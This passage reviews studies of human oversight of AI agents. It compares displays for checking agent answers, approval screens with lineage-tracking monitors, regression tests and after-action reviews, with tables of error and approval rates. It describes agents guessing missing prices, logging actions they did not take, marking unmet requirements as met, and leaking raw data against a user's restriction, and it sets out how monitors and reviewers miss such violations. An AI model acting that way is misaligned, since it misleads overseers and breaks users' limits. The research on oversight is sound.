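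- Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in 1 of 9 attempts.
- Collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site went wrong in 5 of 10.
- Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in 10 of 12.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common failure was guessing the child's ticket price when it could not find it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, although the browser showed only two.

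Participants found the list long and repetitive, and some chose not to check things that worried them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full list of steps.

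| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged properly | Correct answers judged properly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A short written justification, linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

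Participants did different tasks with each display, which may explain some of the difference. But their explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

A flowchart of an agent's steps can look sensible even when one of the steps went wrong. Most people would work out the aquarium savings by opening the website, looking up the prices and multiplying. The flowchart looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up. In the auditor case, the boxes might read "open invoices", "compute totals", "write report" and "send to auditor". A careful assistant would take the same steps, and none of them shows that the report contains raw rows.

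Simply seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

Leaving out the process caused other problems. One participant caught an error by noticing that the steps never included checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Some participants felt lost with the specification, and they went back to the full list of steps eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Participants most liked the specification's list of assumptions, such as which of several possible ticket prices the agent had used. One also praised the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find.

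### Faster, with just as many missed errors

The third study tested a combined design with 12 new participants. The design kept the full list of steps but added a checklist of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary list, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

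Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary list | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
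| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are wide. Only the one for confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The time saving is therefore less certain than its size suggests.

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary list and none with the new interface, and missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each. In terms of oversight, the legitimate approval rate rose slightly and the unsafe approval rate stayed at 46%.

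The new interface also made participants' confidence less useful as a warning of mistakes. With the ordinary list, their average confidence was 5.0 when they correctly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one, so a reviewer could have used low confidence to choose which answers to recheck. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8.

The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick, so it sometimes presented the error that participants were looking for as correct. This is realistic, because an automatic version would make similar mistakes. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

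### Four screens for one approval

Hossain and colleagues studied approval prompts instead of finished answers. Their Cumulative Consent Ledger follows four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. Bind the approval to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of tool calls, and the system checks again if any of them change after the review.
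3. Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the earlier events that matter to it.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the events that support it, and the screen shows any gaps in the record as gaps.

In the auditor case, the restriction "summary totals only" appears at the top of the screen. The file's history and a card with the details of the pending email appear below it. The statement just above the buttons is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. The screen does not show whether this breaks the restriction, so the reviewer still has to compare the two.

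The statement depends on lineage tracking. Whenever the agent writes a file, the tracker gives it at least the combined ancestry of everything the agent used to write it:

`L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)`

Here L is the set of sources behind a file. If the agent copies the rows into report.csv, converts that to a PDF and puts the PDF in a folder, L still includes the invoice table for the CSV, the PDF and the folder. L would also include the invoice table for a file of harmless totals, so the monitor also has to consider how the agent derived the file before it applies the user's restriction.

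The monitor first checks whether the lineage record is complete. If the record is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". Otherwise, the monitor compares the action with the user's policy, and the verdict is "violation" or "allowed".

Lineage matters most for cumulative violations. In a separate test, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 such violations. It detected 48 without the links between files and 16 without any memory of earlier events. A reviewer who relies on the consequence statement would probably miss many of the violations these reduced versions missed, because there would be no consequence to state.

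### Results of the 960 decisions

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe proposals. The first screen gave only a short description of the action. The second added the exact tool arguments, and the third added the user's restriction and a complete log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third.

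| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

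Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. This is unsurprising for cumulative violations, since the first two screens did not show reviewers the user's restriction or the earlier events. The third screen added both, so the study cannot separate their effects. Quoting the restriction takes only one line, and it would be useful to know how much this reduces unsafe approvals without the log.

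Exact details alone are not enough to ensure good decisions. The prompts in Yan's experiment also named the data, recipient or amount in plain language, yet people often approved actions that went beyond the task.

The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of presentation alone. After adjusting for differences such as task and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. The intervals for comprehension and harmless approvals also include zero. Only the interval for time saved, about five seconds per decision, excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

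The ledger did not help with violations that depended on several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether they used the log or the ledger. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, so the researchers suggest adding a small lineage diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The diagram would show where a file's contents came from, whereas the flowchart in the browsing study showed what the agent did next. Nobody has yet tested whether that difference is enough to avoid the same false reassurance.

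All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that the ledger is supposed to prevent. They call for a study that deliberately includes wrong or incomplete statements.

### Better judgment or readier refusal

Overseers approved fewer unsafe proposals with each screen, but they also approved fewer harmless ones, so some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to refuse. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well overseers distinguish unsafe proposals from harmless ones, and the criterion (c) measures how readily they refuse. Hossain and colleagues do not report either measure, so we calculated the figures in the next table from their pooled counts. The last three columns apply the same refusal rates to 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe.

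| Screen | d′ | c | Unsafe proposals refused, of 100 | Harmless proposals refused, of 9,900 | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 0.75 | 45 | 825 | 5.2% |
| Exact arguments | 1.45 | 0.56 | 57 | 990 | 5.4% |
| Restriction and full log | 1.60 | 0.35 | 68 | 1,238 | 5.2% |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 | 76 | 1,403 | 5.1% |

Reviewers with more informative screens were better at telling unsafe proposals from harmless ones, and they also refused more readily. Their readiness to refuse accounts for more of the fall in unsafe approvals. If reviewers with the short description had refused as readily as those with the ledger, but with no change in their ability to tell the two kinds of proposal apart, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe proposals and 79% of harmless ones. Reviewers with the ledger actually approved 24% and 86%, so their better ability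 to tell the two apart reduced approvals of unsafe proposals and increased approvals of harmless ones.

Each of these d′ values is uncertain by about 0.4 either way, even before accounting for each person having made 12 of the decisions. The rise from 1.60 to 1.77 could easily be chance, and the rise from 1.26 to 1.77 might be too.

If one proposal in 100 is unsafe, only about 5% of refusals are correct with the ledger, and the figure is almost the same with every other screen. In every 10,000 proposals, the ledger would stop 31 more unsafe ones than the short description, but also 578 more harmless ones, or about 19 for each additional unsafe one. That is worthwhile if the unsafe action is an irreversible leak and the harmless one can go ahead after a short delay, but not if refusals stop urgent work or lead users to turn the prompts off.

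The calculation assumes that reviewers would behave as they did when half the proposals were unsafe. If they rarely saw a violation, they would probably refuse proposals less often, which would reduce false refusals but let more violations through.

Showing people only the proposals that the monitor flags could make refusals more reliable. If the monitor performed as well as it did in its own test, it would flag about 500 of the 10,000 proposals. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent of the monitor's, about 54% of their refusals would be correct. At the ledger's median time per proposal, the work would fall from 92 hours to less than five. But the reviewers would never see 11 of the 100 unsafe proposals. This is again our own calculation, and the assumption of independence is generous, because the monitor supplies the evidence that the reviewers read.

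### Why speed, confidence and accuracy came apart

The presentations tested in the browsing study and the approval study both improved on a long list of events, but participants in the two studies answered different questions, and the facts they saw came from different sources.

| | Browsing study | Approval study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's question | Is the agent's answer correct? | May this action go ahead? |
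| Source of the displayed facts | The agent's own account, which could be wrong | A trusted record of tool calls and file lineage |
| Does the new display give a verdict? | Yes, for each requirement | No |
| Errors missed, list of events | 11 of 24 | 39 of 120 |
| Errors missed, new display | 11 of 24 | 29 of 120 |
| Confidence with the new display | Higher when people missed errors | A better match with the results |

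Both new displays reduced the time people spent searching, but a faster search doesn't necessarily reveal the error. For example, a reviewer who clicks on a green tick and sees a plausible screenshot finishes sooner than one who reads the whole list, even if the agent used the wrong ticket price.

Accuracy improves only if the display contains information that distinguishes good cases from bad ones. In the approval study, the log and the ledger always met this condition, because the restriction and the relevant events were on the screen. In the browsing study, the fact participants needed could be on a website the agent never visited. One participant in that study complained that citations make people follow the agent's path and leave them unable to check other sources. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem. People who supervised an agent were better at avoiding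 manipulative website designs, but their attention narrowed to the agent's path and they became less aware of the manipulation.

The confidence results are harder to compare because the browsing study used a scale from 1 to 7 and the approval study used the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.164 with the log to 0.143 with the ledger. This is only modest evidence that people became better at recognising their own doubtful decisions, because the score can also fall when they just make fewer mistakes.

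People's impressions of a display are a poor substitute for these measures. When eight participants in the second browsing study ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full list of steps came first, although people had missed many errors with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, also found that people are often unaware of their own lapses in oversight.

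Other studies of agent interfaces have measured speed more than judgment. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a new interface cut the time eight people took to answer questions about agents' runs by 38%, from 145 seconds per question to 90. They looked up facts, such as what an agent had produced, and did not have to approve anything. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) changed the timing of checks instead of the display. Its 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster when the agent asked for confirmation at selected points along the way, and 81% preferred this to a single check at the end.

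Speed and accuracy can improve together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court files to check whether a claim met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant linked its findings to passages in the documents. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, reviewers worked 24% to 34% faster, and their confidence did not rise significantly. These reviewers had a fixed list of requirements and a closed set of documents, so they could often answer the question from a cited passage. The auditor case is closer to this than to the open web, if the record includes the user's restriction and the contents of report.csv.

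### Tests that come with a verdict

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement of any of these 2026 studies. Some agents rewrite their own reusable instructions and code, and an edit that helps with one task can break another. Its system turns records of past runs into tests, then runs them on every proposed edit. For example, a test might require the agent to remove duplicate documents before ranking them, even if the final answer looks right without this step.

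Eighteen graduate students in software engineering made 1,080 judgments about whether an edit preserved the earlier behaviour. They saw the changed text alone, with three raw traces, or with the tests and their results.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful edits judged correctly | Harmless edits judged correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed text only | 57.3% | 52.1% | 95.2 s |
| Changed text and raw traces | 68.0% | 66.2% | 82.7 s |
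| Changed text and tests | 85.1% | 84.1% | 61.4 s |

Unlike the ledger, the tests improved judgments of harmful and harmless cases about equally, so the reviewers did not simply become stricter. The raw traces also helped, but less than the tests, and they took longer to read.

Reviewers also saw whether the edit had passed the tests. In a separate check on 600 edits, half of them harmful, the system wrongly rejected 8% of harmless edits and missed 11% of harmful ones. A reviewer who repeated its verdict would therefore have been right about 90% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the actual reviewers. The experiment shows that accurate verdicts help people, but it doesn't show that the tests helped them understand the edit or notice when a verdict was wrong.

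Passing test results can mislead overseers when the tests are weak. Yi and colleagues tried edits that made an agent take an irreversible action, such as sending something outside before validating it, and the system missed 47% of them. A test for the auditor agent might check only that report.csv exists and that the email arrived. An overseer who trusted those passing results would approve the plan even though the email leaks data.

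A fairer comparison would give all reviewers the same facts and withhold the verdict, as the approval study did. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a related experiment on code written by agents. Reviewers would see the changed code alone, the raw trace, or evidence extracted from the trace. The main measure would be how often they approve incorrect changes, because overall accuracy can hide these mistaken approvals.

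### Asking the overseer to explain what happened

Another approach changes what the overseer does with the evidence, rather than the evidence itself. The US Army developed after-action reviews to examine people's decisions in training. A facilitator leads a team through what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. After-Action Review for AI applies the same questions to an AI agent's decisions, one at a time.

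Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this with 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an AI lose a simplified game of *StarCraft II*. The game paused at two decisions and showed a diagram of the moves the AI had considered, what it predicted would happen after each, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten faults. For example, the AI predicted two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round.

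Everyone saw the same diagrams. The 33 people in the review group had to write down what the AI had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram row by row, answering similar questions about each problem they reported, and could label it. The other 32 people wrote down only what the AI had done and searched the diagram however they liked.

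| Average per person | With the structured review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were right (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

More people in the review group found each of the ten faults, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real. If the questions had only made people more suspicious, that share would have fallen. The scores for finding faults and for reporting them correctly were both still low, even though the researchers had exaggerated some of the faults to make them easier to see.

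The questions may not be the only reason the review group did better, because its members also spent significantly more time on the task, had to finish one row before starting another, and could use labels. People whose labels referred to game concepts, arithmetic or the AI's predictions tended to find more faults, but that may be because they understood the game better. Khanna and colleagues found no significant difference in reported workload, although about a fifth of participants did not complete that questionnaire.

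This kind of review suits a finished run better than a pending action, because participants had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision. In the auditor case, an investigator would start at e5 by writing that the agent should have saved totals but saved raw rows, probably because of the vendor note. An overseer at an approval screen has time for perhaps one such question. Before the approve button becomes active, the screen could ask what the auditor will receive, which nobody can answer from the file name alone.

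It is unknown whether one question would be enough. The participants also knew from the start that the AI would lose, so the experiment does not show how often the same questions would lead people to find fault with a sound decision.
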